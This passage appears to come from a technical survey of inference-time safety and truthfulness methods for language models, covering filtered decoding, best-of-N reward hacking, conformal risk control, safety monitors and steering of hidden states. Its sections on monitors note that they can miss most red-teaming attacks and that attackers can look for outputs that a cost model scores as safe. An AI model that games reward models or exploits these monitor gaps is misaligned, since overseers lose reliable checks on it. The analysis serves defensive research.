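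After recalibration, the filter intervenes on a new safe output with probability at most $\alpha$, provided that output is drawn in the same way as those used for recalibration. This bound holds however bad the guide is, but it does not limit how many unsafe outputs get through. A guide that produced random scores would also satisfy the bound, even though it would catch unsafe outputs no more often than safe ones.

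The implementation also departs from strict masking. It draws up to 40 candidate tokens from the base model and accepts the first whose score reaches the threshold. If none does, it uses the one with the highest score, so the method can write a token that should have been excluded by the guide's own scores. This was uncommon in the experiments except at the strictest setting on one dataset.

### How well it worked

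Einbinder and colleagues tested the method on small open models with prompts from three safety datasets. Their guide was a small neural network that took the base model's hidden states as input. They trained it on several responses to each of 5,000 prompts, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to label the responses as safe or unsafe. They used the same Llama model to judge the outputs of the experiments.

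| Dataset | Base model | Controlled decoding | Value-filtered decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0.84 | 0.905 | 0.935 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.76 | 0.795 | 0.935 |
| BeaverTails | 0.86 | 0.885 | 0.925 |

The figures are the share of outputs judged harmless. The comparison favors the filter. Controlled decoding ran at $\lambda = 0.2$, the weakest of the five strengths in the study. At that strength, a token with a perfect score gains at most 22% over a token with a score of 0. The standard errors are two to three percentage points, so only the gap on PKU-SafeRLHF is clearly larger than chance would explain. On that dataset the filter ran at $\alpha = 0.85$, which Einbinder and colleagues advise against because it allows the filter to change up to 85% of safe outputs.

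Results on HH-RLHF show what the extra safety costs:

| Allowed false interventions ($\alpha$) | Harmless | Helpful | Identical to the base model's output | Fallback rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 64% | 1.5% |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44% | 4.5% |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31% | 9.5% |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 13% | 68.0% |

When the filter was allowed to change at most 5% of safe outputs, it made no measurable difference to safety, since 84% of the base model's outputs were already harmless. It raised that share to 93.5% only when allowed to change nearly half of the safe outputs. The small loss of helpfulness is partly intended, because the judge counted complying with a harmful request as helpful.

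For a given level of safety, value-filtered decoding stayed closest to the base model's text in every setting tested. The other methods changed every output. At equal safety, value-filtered decoding was about as helpful as the others, with no advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF.

Individual outputs show the filter both working and failing. Asked for tips for an aspiring jewel thief, the base model began by offering help, then gave advice on planning a heist. With the filter, the response opened the same way but turned to jewellery appraisal. When a user asked about Molotov cocktails, the base model declined and suggested learning about the history of the name. The filter changed this safe answer into one that began to explain what the bottle contains.

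The judge agreed with the researchers on 256 of 280 examples (91%), and a 9% disagreement rate is large compared with the differences between most of the methods. Using the same model as labeller and judge also hides some errors, because a guide that learns the model's mistakes is scored as correct when it repeats them. The judge also had some unusual instructions, such as to label any answer containing a slur unsafe, even if the answer quoted the word to condemn it.

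### Sensitivity to errors in the guide

Every error in a score changes the exponential weights, and the effect grows with $\lambda$. Einbinder and colleagues prove that if each score is off by at most $\eta$, up to $\tanh(\lambda\eta/2)$ of the probability can end up on the wrong tokens. For $\eta = 0.1$, this limit is 10% with $\lambda = 2$ and 46% with $\lambda = 10$.

With thresholding, an error matters only when it moves a score across the threshold. If the values are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.95 and the threshold is 0.5, no error smaller than 0.3 changes anything. But if a token's true value is 0.52, an error of 0.03 can remove it completely. Thresholding is therefore more robust when most values are far from the threshold, and can be less robust when many are close.

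Einbinder and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the guide's scores. Value-filtered decoding had a higher share of harmless outputs than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons, but its share was also higher before noise was added. With the most noise, its share fell by 6 points on PKU-SafeRLHF and 3 on BeaverTails, while controlled decoding's share did not fall on PKU-SafeRLHF and fell by 1.5 points on BeaverTails. At $\lambda = 0.2$, controlled decoding hardly responds to the scores, so noise in them can't have much effect. The experiment does not test the strong settings at which the theory predicts trouble.

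### Over-optimising the guide

Random noise in the guide's scores also does less harm than the errors that a search finds, because a method that looks for the highest score tends to find outputs whose scores are too high. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

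Suppose that out of every 1,000 outputs, 839 are safe, 160 are unsafe and get low scores, and one is unsafe but gets the highest score of all. A single output is unsafe 16.1% of the time. With best-of-4 sampling, this falls to about 0.5%, because at least one of the four is nearly always safe. But the more outputs we draw, the more likely we are to include the mis-scored one, and best-of-N always picks it. With 100 outputs the failure rate rises to 9.5%, and with 1,000 it is 63%.

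Accepting the first output with a score above a set threshold avoids most of this. In the example, it would return the mis-scored output only once in 840 times, however many attempts it was allowed, which is a reason to prefer a threshold to searching for the highest score. Value-filtered decoding mostly has this advantage, since it takes the first candidate that passes and looks for the highest score only when every candidate fails.

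Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as best-of-N draws more outputs. Typically, it rises and then falls. Their paper provides an algorithm for finding the peak so that developers can stop there. The algorithm requires true quality scores for a set of examples, which for a semantic property usually means human labels.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, tested best-of-N sampling on school mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers. They drew 8,192 answers per problem from the small model Phi-3-Mini and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

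| Size of the reward model | Change in accuracy relative to the base model |
|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% |
| 2 billion | +4.1% |
| 3 billion | +12.1% |
| 7 billion | +13.1% |

With the smallest reward model, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of answers grew, while the reward model's scores kept rising. The two largest reward models still improved accuracy substantially with this much selection, so over-optimisation is not inevitable in practice. However, these results come from mathematics problems and give little evidence about how often a safety classifier makes the kind of mistake that a search would find.

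Huang and colleagues also propose a more cautious algorithm, which limits how much more likely a high score can make an answer. With the smallest reward model, it turned the loss of 5.6% into a gain of 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the largest, it did no better than best-of-N. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) studies win rate, which is based on pairwise comparisons of outputs. It finds that best-of-N is still open to over-optimisation by this measure and gives a variant that provably eliminates the problem.

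Better algorithms can't make up for everything that a guide gets wrong. Huang and colleagues prove that for every method that relies on an imperfect guide, there are cases in which it falls short of the desired distribution by at least

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the guide's typical error on the base model's outputs, and $C$ measures how rare the desired outputs are under the base model. For the conditioned distribution, $C$ is one divided by the base model's probability of a safe output. If a prompt leads to safe outputs 1% of the time, $C$ is 100, and a typical error of 0.04 can make a shortfall of 0.1 unavoidable. A guide that is accurate on average may therefore fail on the prompts where the base model is least likely to produce safe outputs.

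## Guarantees stated as probabilities

A decoder that relies on a learned guide can't guarantee that no unsafe output will appear. Some methods instead have a proven upper bound on how often unsafe outputs appear. The value of that bound depends on what counts as safe, which random draws the probability covers (tokens, prompts or calibration data), and the assumptions behind the proof.

### A budget for unsafe content

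*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) treats generation as a constrained Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions with costs. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token. A finished response has a task cost, which is lower for more helpful responses. Each new token also has a safety cost of zero or more, and the total safety cost must stay within a budget $d$.

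The usual version of this problem limits only the average total safety cost per response. With a budget of 10, a decoder could write nine responses with a cost of 0 and one with a cost of 60, for an average of 6. InferenceGuard, the method in the paper, aims to keep every response within the budget.

It does this by adding the remaining budget $z$ to the state. Without the discount factor in the paper's version, the budget changes as follows:

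$$z_{t+1} = z_t - c(y_t), \qquad z_0 = d,$$

where $c(y_t)$ is the safety cost of the new token in its context. If three tokens cost 4, 3 and 5, the budget falls from 10 to 6, then 3, then −2. Since costs are never negative, a response that has overspent can't recover. InferenceGuard then replaces the two costs with a single one, which equals the task cost while some budget remains and is infinite once the budget has run out. The best decoder is the one with the lowest expected cost.

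Ji and colleagues prove that if this lowest expected cost is finite, the best decoder stays within the budget "almost surely", meaning with probability 1. This is because any positive probability of an infinite cost would make the expected cost infinite. The theorem also needs some technical conditions, such as bounded costs for every finite penalty and a form of continuity, to ensure that a best decoder exists. The finite-cost requirement matters more in practice. It means that the prompt must have at least one response within the budget, and a polite refusal usually meets this requirement.

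Only the choice of tokens is random here. The theorem holds separately for each prompt that meets its conditions, so it is a claim of soundness. But "safe" means only that the safety costs add up to no more than $d$. If the cost function gives a euphemistic sexual scene a total of 2, and $d$ is at least 2, the scene counts as safe under the theorem.

### The critic and the search

Like exact values, the best decoder is generally too hard to compute. InferenceGuard therefore uses a critic, a small neural network that reads the base model's hidden states and the remaining budget. It predicts whether any budget will be left at the end and what the task cost will be. Ji and colleagues trained it on five responses by the base model to each training prompt. The decoder then uses beam search:

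1. The base model writes several candidate blocks of tokens.
2. The critic scores each block. If it gives the response more than a 50% chance of staying within the budget, the score is the predicted task cost. Otherwise the block gets a large fixed penalty.
3. The decoder keeps the best blocks and extends them. For finished responses it uses the actual costs instead of the critic's predictions.

If no block looks safe, the decoder samples again and avoids the tokens that the failed blocks had in the same positions.

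The theorem doesn't cover this procedure. The critic can be wrong, and the search explores only a few of the possible continuations. The penalty is also finite, so if every finished candidate is over budget, the search can still return one of them. The method would be sound relative to the cost function if it returned a fixed refusal in that case, but so would any output filter that uses the same function.

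Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF with a budget of 10. It kept 91.04% of responses within the budget with Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, and 100% with Beaver-7B-v3, which does. About one Alpaca response in eleven therefore exceeded a limit that the ideal decoder would almost surely stay within. Both figures come from the cost model that guided the search, so they don't measure how many responses a person would consider harmful.

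Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) to future work. An exact solution would also stay within the budget on these prompts if they met the theorem's conditions. However, an attacker could look for harmful responses to which the cost model assigns a low cost.

### Conformal risk control

One can also accept that a guide makes mistakes and count them on a labelled sample. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) shows how to use these counts to choose a threshold that keeps the average failure rate on new cases below a chosen target.

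Suppose a chatbot shows an answer only if a guide's safety score reaches a threshold, and otherwise refuses. We want at most 5% of prompts to lead to an unsafe answer. We collect 100 prompts, let the model answer them, and ask people to label the answers. Then we count how many unsafe answers would get through at each of four thresholds:

| Threshold | Unsafe answers shown, out of 100 | Adjusted rate |
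|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9 | 10/101 = 9.9% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6/101 = 5.9% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 5/101 = 4.95% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 2/101 = 2.0% |

The obvious choice would be 0.5, which let through exactly 5%. Conformal risk control adds one imaginary failure and one prompt to the count, and picks the most lenient threshold whose adjusted rate is at most 5%, which is 0.6. In general, with $n$ calibration examples, losses between 0 and $B$, and a target $\alpha$, the condition is

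$$\frac{L_1(\lambda) + \dots + L_n(\lambda) + B}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $L_i(\lambda)$ is the loss on example $i$ at threshold $\lambda$.

To see why this works, suppose we add the next user's prompt to the 100 calibration prompts. If we knew the results for all 101, we could pick the most lenient threshold at which at most five of them fail. Each of the 101 is equally likely to be the new prompt, so the new prompt would fail with probability at most 5/101. We don't know its result, so we count it as a failure. This can only make the threshold stricter, and a stricter threshold never lets through more unsafe answers.

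The bound is valid even if the guide is useless, but the threshold may then have to be so high that the chatbot refuses nearly everything. The proof assumes that the calibration prompts and the new prompt are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This holds if they are independent draws from the same distribution. The proof also assumes that raising the threshold never increases the loss, and that some setting, such as refusing every time, is always safe enough.

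The labels define "safe" here, so the bound can refer directly to human judgment. In one application of *Conf-Gen*, a generalisation of the method to generative models, Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues aim to stop an image generator from reproducing memorised pictures. The software changes more and more of the prompt until a score passes the threshold. Ten people judge each calibration image, and the guarantee concerns the average share of people who would say a new image is not a copy.

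*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the guarantee averages over the calibration data as well as the new case. A developer has only one calibration set, which may happen to contain unusually few failures. If the true failure rate at some threshold is 8%, about 9% of calibration sets of 100 prompts will show four failures or fewer. A stricter version of the method requires the true rate to be below the target for, say, 90% of calibration sets. In the example, this version would allow only one failure among the 100 prompts instead of four.

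Sometimes the target is out of reach without many refusals. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, considers the error rate among the outputs that a system actually shows. If a fraction $\mu$ of all outputs is wrong and at most a fraction $\alpha$ of those shown may be, the system must withhold at least

$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

of them, however good its scores are. With an error rate of 24% and a target of 10%, this comes to 15.6%. A decoder can do better than a filter here if it replaces a bad output with a good one.

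### Checking one claim at a time

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) combines a statistical bound with a decoder that can go back and rewrite. The base model writes until it reaches the likely end of a claim, such as a full stop or a new line. A guardrail model, a classifier for unsafe content, then scores the text. If the score is too poor, the decoder deletes the last claim and samples another. If it gets stuck, it perturbs the base model's stored internal state to produce more varied text.

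The risk of an output is one minus the probability the guardrail assigns to "safe". Kang and colleagues measure the average risk on a calibration set and add a margin for sampling error. For example, if the average is 0.05 on 1,000 prompts, their formula gives an upper bound of just under 0.07 with 95% confidence.

The theorem is worded as a bound on the risk of each new output, but its proof supports only a bound on the average risk. If 5% of outputs have a risk of 1 and the rest have a risk of 0, the average meets a bound of 0.05, but those 5% exceed it no matter how much calibration data there is.

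According to a second theorem, the rewriting procedure samples from the conditioned distribution. The theorem assumes that a text with an unsafe claim stays unsafe whatever follows, so it doesn't cover false statements that a later sentence corrects. Even with this assumption, it fails in simple cases. Suppose the first claim is A or B with equal probability, and both pass. The second claim passes 10% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B. Under the conditioned distribution, the text starts with A 10% of the time. But the decoder keeps the first claim and resamples only the second, so its output starts with A half the time. Masking distorts the output in the same way.

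In experiments on two sets of harmful requests, with jailbreak strings added to the prompts, C-SafeGen had the lowest average risk of the six methods tested. Every setting that Kang and colleagues certified for a risk of at most 0.10 stayed below that level. The decoder took about 7 seconds per response, or under 5 with caching, and choosing the best of ten complete responses took over 40 seconds.

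The tests support the bound only for attacks like those in the experiment, and only when the guardrail's scores are used to measure safety. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the guardrail may be biased or incomplete and that new attack strategies may compromise safety.

### A bound on false alarms

A proved bound may also limit a different error from the one that matters most for safety. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a monitor, CRC Monitor, that checks a safety score after each token, reasoning step or conversation turn. It raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold, and the system can then stop the model. Its main guarantee, like that of the calibrated threshold in value-filtered decoding, limits how often the method interferes with safe outputs.

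The monitor kept false alarms at or below the chosen level in the experiments, but the share of unsafe outputs that it caught varied widely. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a news article about the work, gives figures for a permitted false-alarm rate of 20%:

| Outputs monitored | Unsafe or incorrect outputs caught |
|---|---|
| Mathematics solutions by Mistral-7B-Instruct | about 80% |
| Mathematics solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 75% |
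| FineHarm, a set of harmful and harmless responses | almost 99.5% |
| Anthropic's red-teaming conversations | 32% |

On FineHarm, the score came from a classifier trained on that dataset to detect harm token by token. For the red-teaming conversations, in which people tried to make a model misbehave, it came from Llama Guard, a general-purpose classifier. The monitor missed about two thirds of the harmful red-teaming conversations without violating its guarantee. A more complex monitor that used the whole history of scores caught 54% of them, but it raised the alarm after 55% of the conversation on average, compared with 26% for the simpler monitor.

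Schirmer and colleagues show how to bound missed detections instead. The calibration set then consists of unsafe outputs, and the method picks the lowest threshold that catches enough of them. In their mathematics experiments, this kept misses at the chosen level, but setting that level low led to many false alarms. A 1% limit on misses also requires at least 99 unsafe examples, even if the monitor catches every one, because the calculation adds one imaginary failure.

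### Staying close to a safe model

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with two models. One is a safe model whose failure rate is already acceptable, and the other is a newer model that performs better but may be less safe. (In the paper's title, "policy" means a rule for choosing actions, such as a model's output distribution.) Their method samples from

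$$q_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \min\big(\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x),\ \beta\, \pi_{\text{safe}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

$\beta$ limits how far the combined model can depart from the safe one. Suppose the safe model gives some response 1% of the time and the new model gives it 20% of the time. With $\beta = 5$, the method caps the response's weight at 5% before rescaling. The combined model matches the safe model when $\beta$ is very small and the new model when $\beta$ is very large.

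The calibration data are labelled outputs of the safe model. To estimate the failure rate for a given $\beta$, the method reweights these outputs, so that one which is three times as likely under $q_\beta$ counts three times as much. It starts with a small $\beta$, increases it in steps, and stops before the estimated rate, with an allowance for the unknown new case, exceeds the target $\alpha$. For failures that count as 0 or 1, the resulting failure rate is at most

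$$\alpha + \max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how much the chosen $\beta$ typically changes, in relative terms, if one calibration example is replaced. With $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the limit is about 6%.

The proof assumes that the safe model is safe enough, that the prompts keep coming from the same distribution, and that the weights are exact. In practice, Prinster and colleagues have to estimate the weights.

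The paper's main test with a language model used strings of 32 symbols that imitate the design of biological molecules. Without control, the share of strings that broke the design rules soon rose above 80%, and the method held it near the chosen level. Some controlled versions found slightly better strings than the uncontrolled model because they wasted fewer attempts, but their permitted failure rates were above 60%, far too high for a chatbot. The paper does not test the method on harmful prose.

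### Average prompts and particular prompts

A low average failure rate can hide a group of prompts on which the method always fails. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for none under 25. Similarly, a chatbot with a failure rate of 1% might fail on every prompt in a language that makes up 1% of its traffic.

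Ideally, the bound would hold for each prompt separately, but Barber and colleagues explain that, without further assumptions, only methods too cautious to be useful can guarantee this. Their formal result concerns predictions from continuous measurements, but prompts pose a similar difficulty. Most long prompts never occur twice, so a calibration set contains no direct evidence about the next one. We have to assume that similar prompts lead to similar results, and a small change of wording can break that assumption.

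Failure rates are easier to guarantee for groups than for individuals, but protecting every possible group requires a very low overall rate. An overall rate of one in 100,000 guarantees a rate of at most 1% in any group that makes up at least one prompt in 1,000, because even if all the failures fell in one such group, they would be at most 1% of its prompts. For prediction intervals, Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better than this without assumptions. A developer who cares about particular groups, such as teenagers or Welsh speakers, can instead calibrate a separate threshold for each.

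A bound on the average failure rate also tells us very little about what a determined attacker can do, because attackers deliberately choose prompts that fail. If only one prompt in 10,000 produces an unsafe answer, and does so reliably, the average failure rate is 0.01%, but someone who finds that prompt can use it every time. The bound may still be roughly right for all users together. If 2% of prompts come from attackers who always succeed and the failure rate for everyone else is 5%, the overall rate is 6.9%.

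Calibration can cover attacks that are specified in advance. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that one can count an example as a failure if any of a fixed set of altered versions fails. For instance, a developer could test 50 rewordings of each calibration prompt and use the worst result. The bound would then hold even if users always picked the worst of those 50, but it would not cover other rewordings. *Conf-Guard* (2026), which applies conformal methods to detecting multi-turn jailbreaks, lists the constant development of new jailbreak techniques as a main limitation for this reason.

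The distribution can also shift without an attacker. Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another on which the model's error rate was above the target. In 14 of 16 such transfers, the error rate among the outputs shown was still above the target.

### How many tests a small probability needs

Suppose we test a decoder on $n$ independent prompts and see no failures. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when

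$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. If the true rate were higher than this, we would see at least one failure in $n$ trials more than 95% of the time. If we see none, we can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is at most about $3/n$.

With 300 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. If InferenceGuard's perfect score with Beaver covers all 3,400 test prompts in the dataset, the bound is about 0.09%, or one in 1,100, for similar prompts and failures as judged by the cost model. To support a claim of at most one failure in a million, we would need about three million clean trials, or about 4.7 million trials in all if one failed. At that rate, a service that produces a billion answers a day would still have about 1,000 failures a day.

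Labelling the outputs may be harder than generating them. At one minute per output, three million outputs would take one person about 25 years of full-time work. A classifier is much faster, but it may miss some unsafe outputs. If it misses 30% of them at random, finding none in $n$ outputs only bounds the unsafe rate at about $4.3/n$. If it always misses one kind of unsafe output, testing more outputs will not reveal that kind.

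The trials also have to be independent and resemble actual use. A thousand rewordings of each of 3,000 prompts are not three million independent trials. After an update to the model or the guide, the old trials no longer directly support the bound, because they tested a different system.

Searching for failures can be a far more efficient way to show that a system is unsafe than random testing. A single failure disproves a claim that failures never happen. But if a search finds nothing, the $3/n$ rule doesn't apply, because the searcher did not draw the prompts at random from those that users send.

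## Evidence on truthfulness

People use "truthful" for at least four properties, and a decoding method that improves one can worsen another. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Washington State and supplies a passage that wrongly names Tacoma.

- "Olympia" is true of the world. To check this, a decoder needs the facts, for example from a database.
- "Tacoma" agrees with the supplied source. A decoder can check this with only the passage and a test of whether it supports the answer.
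- "Seattle" agrees with what the model itself represents as true, if the model has learned the wrong capital. A decoder would have to find this in the model's hidden states and tell it apart from whatever the model is about to write.
- "I don't know" abstains. To decide when to abstain, a decoder needs an estimate of how likely an answer is to be right, and a rule for how likely is likely enough.

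Research on truthfulness often conflates factual correctness, support from retrieved documents, abstention and honesty. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* points out that many methods label a correct statement a hallucination only because the retrieved documents don't support it. The benchmark TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, counts "I have no comment" as a truthful answer. Researchers therefore usually multiply the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes that the benchmark mainly measures factual correctness, not whether a model reports what it represents as true.

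### Contrasting layers

A language model normally computes next-token probabilities from the hidden state of its last layer, but they can also be computed from earlier layers. In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) did this with LLaMA models and found that predictions of names and dates kept changing in the last few layers, while predictions of words like "was" settled early. They concluded that the model adds factual knowledge in its later layers. In their illustration, "Seattle" has a similar probability in every layer as the capital of Washington State, while the probability of "Olympia" rises in the later layers.

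DoLa therefore scores each token $v$ by how much its probability has grown,

$$\log \frac{q_N(v)}{q_M(v)},$$

where $q_N$ comes from the last layer and $q_M$ from the early layer that differs most from it. Only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's final probability are eligible. Suppose the last layer gives "Seattle" 60% and "Olympia" 40%, and the early layer gives them 60% and 5%. The ratios are 1 and 8, so DoLa raises "Olympia" to 89%.

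On four LLaMA models, DoLa raised the product of truthfulness and informativeness on TruthfulQA by 12 to 17 percentage points. The smallest model's score rose from 26.9% to 40.8%.

The gains mostly disappeared when *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on the multiple-choice version of the benchmark. The paper first corrected an error in the original scoring that could favour answers because of their length. The table shows the share of probability that some of the models gave to true answers.

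| Model | Ordinary decoding | DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, 7B (original scoring) | 41% | 64% |
| Llama 1, 7B (corrected) | 41% | 52% |
| Pythia, 6.9B | 37% | 52% |
| Llama 2, 7B | 43% | 44% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 49% | 49% |
| Llama 3, 70B | 56% | 56% |
| Qwen 2, 72B | 63% | 46% |

Da Silva and colleagues suggest that DoLa's assumption about layers is wrong. They found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers rose sharply at the same layer, so comparing with earlier layers does little to tell them apart. *PruneCD* (2025) found another problem in Llama-3.1-8B. The early layers that DoLa chose had an average entropy of 11.75, compared with 1.37 for the full model. An even spread over that model's roughly 128,000 tokens would have an entropy of about 11.8, so the early layers' probabilities are nearly equal and dividing by them changes almost nothing.

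Researchers are still working on better ways to choose the early layer. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results equal to or better than DoLa's on two benchmarks, but leaves free-form answers to future work. On models where DoLa does no better than ordinary decoding, matching DoLa is no improvement over ordinary decoding.

### Contrasting prompts with and without a source

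Context-aware decoding aims at agreement with a supplied source. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, gave LLaMA a passage that listed Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022. Asked how many times Argentina had won, the model still answered "Two", which had been right when it was trained. Their method runs the model twice at each step, once with the passage $c$ and once without it, and samples from

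$$q(v) \propto p(v \mid c, x, y_{<t}) \left( \frac{p(v \mid c, x, y_{<t})}{p(v \mid x, y_{<t})} \right)^{\alpha},$$

where $x$ is the question and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Say the model gives "Two" 60% and "Three" 40% with the passage, and 90% and 10% without it. With $\alpha = 1$, "Three" rises to 80%.

NQ-Swap is a set of questions, each paired with a passage in which the right answer has been replaced by another name. On this test, context-aware decoding raised the share of LLaMA-30B's answers that matched the altered passage from 9.6% to 37.7%. With the original passages, accuracy rose from 23.8% to 34.0%.

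Context-aware decoding helps newer models less, and it can make their answers worse. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) tested the method on six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families. Scores rose by 7.8 points on passages that contradict what the model has memorised, but fell by 2.1 points on ordinary passages, where 7.1% of the answers that had been right became wrong. The 7.8-point gain measures agreement with the source, and because the contradicting passages are false, the method also made the models write more falsehoods about the world. It is worth using only if the source is more reliable than the model's memory.

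Lee and colleagues' own method contrasts the prompt with two altered versions instead of one. One version has an instruction to ignore the passage, and the other has an unrelated passage. With a separate strength for each contrast, the method gained 7.2 points on false passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones, though it still made 3.7% of correct answers on ordinary passages wrong.

Context-aware decoding does worse when the passage is related to the question but doesn't answer it. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions with such passages. Ordinary decoding with the passage gave the exact expected answer 36% of the time, and context-aware decoding 11%. When a language model graded the answers and accepted other wordings, ordinary decoding scored 51% and context-aware decoding 33%. Context-aware decoding can also fail when the passage contains the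 right answer. One model was asked who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, and was given a passage naming Michael Gambon. It answered correctly with ordinary decoding, but with context-aware decoding it named Richard Harris, the actor who had died.

Tao and Agrawal propose ignoring the passage whenever it hardly changes the prediction and the model is confident without it. This raised exact matches on the misleading passages to 66%, but by the judge's count it scored 52%, against 51% for ordinary decoding. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared seven techniques, including two derived from context-aware decoding, on 11 models. No technique both improved the use of relevant passages and protected the model from irrelevant ones. On the two more realistic of the three datasets, the average gain across all types of passage was close to zero.

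### Steering hidden states

If a model represents a fact correctly but writes something else, one could try to change its hidden states instead of its next-token probabilities. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, did this in three steps:

1. They collected true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on each of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The best probe told true answers from false ones 83% of the time.
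2. They selected the heads with the most accurate probes and found the direction in which each head's activations differ between true and false answers.
3. While the model wrote, they added $\alpha\sigma\theta$ to the output of each selected head at every token, where $\theta$ is the direction, $\sigma$ is how much the activations normally vary along it, and $\alpha$ is the strength.

"Inference-Time Intervention" shifts a model's internal activations during generation in directions associated with truthful answers. On the TruthfulQA benchmark, this raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a chatbot built on LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1%. Larger shifts made answers more truthful but less helpful.

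Li and colleagues took their results as a sign that models contain more accurate information than their answers show. In LLaMA-7B, the probes were about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers. Part of this gap may reflect the probes' easier task. A probe only has to tell a true answer from a false one, which random guessing gets right half the time, whereas the model has to produce the answer.

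Later versions have also improved TruthfulQA scores. *REAL* (2025) chooses the heads differently and raised the truthfulness of Qwen2.5-7B from 57% to 81%. The share of informative answers rose only from 26% to 40%, so most answers were still uninformative. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) improved the combined score of Llama-3-8B by about 17% while keeping more than 96% of answers informative. *IDEEA* (2026) picks the direction according to the input. In tests on six models, it gained about twice as much as the best competing method and avoided what the paper calls the "refusal-collapse" of the original method. A model that stops answering scores well when truthfulness is measured alone, so a higher truthfulness score may only mean that the model abstains more often.

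In a test on ordinary trivia questions, by contrast, steering did not correct a single wrong answer. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise wrong answers in seven models with up to 7 billion parameters, then steered along the probes' directions at six strengths. They intervened at only one layer and one position, far less than Li and colleagues did, and acknowledge that a broader intervention might work. Their probes were also not especially good at detecting errors. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probability the model gave to its own answer was a better indicator of error than the probe.

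It's also unclear whether a model has one general direction for truth. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) finds that the directions for different tasks are almost at right angles, so steering a model along one has little effect along another. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that some earlier probes failed on statements containing a negation, but also that probes trained on more than 40 datasets transfer better. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reconciles such findings by proposing that general and specialised directions coexist. It also cites evidence that when a model has been told to deceive, probes can track the answer it was told to give instead of the truth. A decoder that relies on a probe could then make the model more likely to give the false answer.

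Even a perfect probe would give access only to what the model represents, which may be wrong or out of date.

### Dropping unsupported claims

Unlike these methods, some filters come with a guarantee, because they break an answer into separate claims and remove the doubtful ones. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024), by Mohri and Hashimoto, introduced this approach. A language model splits the answer into claims, and a scoring method gives each one a confidence score. The filter keeps only the claims that score above a threshold and joins them together.

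Suppose we want the remaining text to be free of false claims 90% of the time. We take 99 answers, have people label each claim as true or false, and record the highest score of any false claim in each answer, or zero if there is none. We sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest and use the 90th as the threshold. By the same exchangeability argument as in conformal risk control, the highest score of any false claim in a new answer exceeds the threshold at most 10% of the time. When it doesn't, the filter removes every false claim.

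*Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to answers that use retrieved documents. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends it to chains of reasoning, where removing one step can leave later steps without support.

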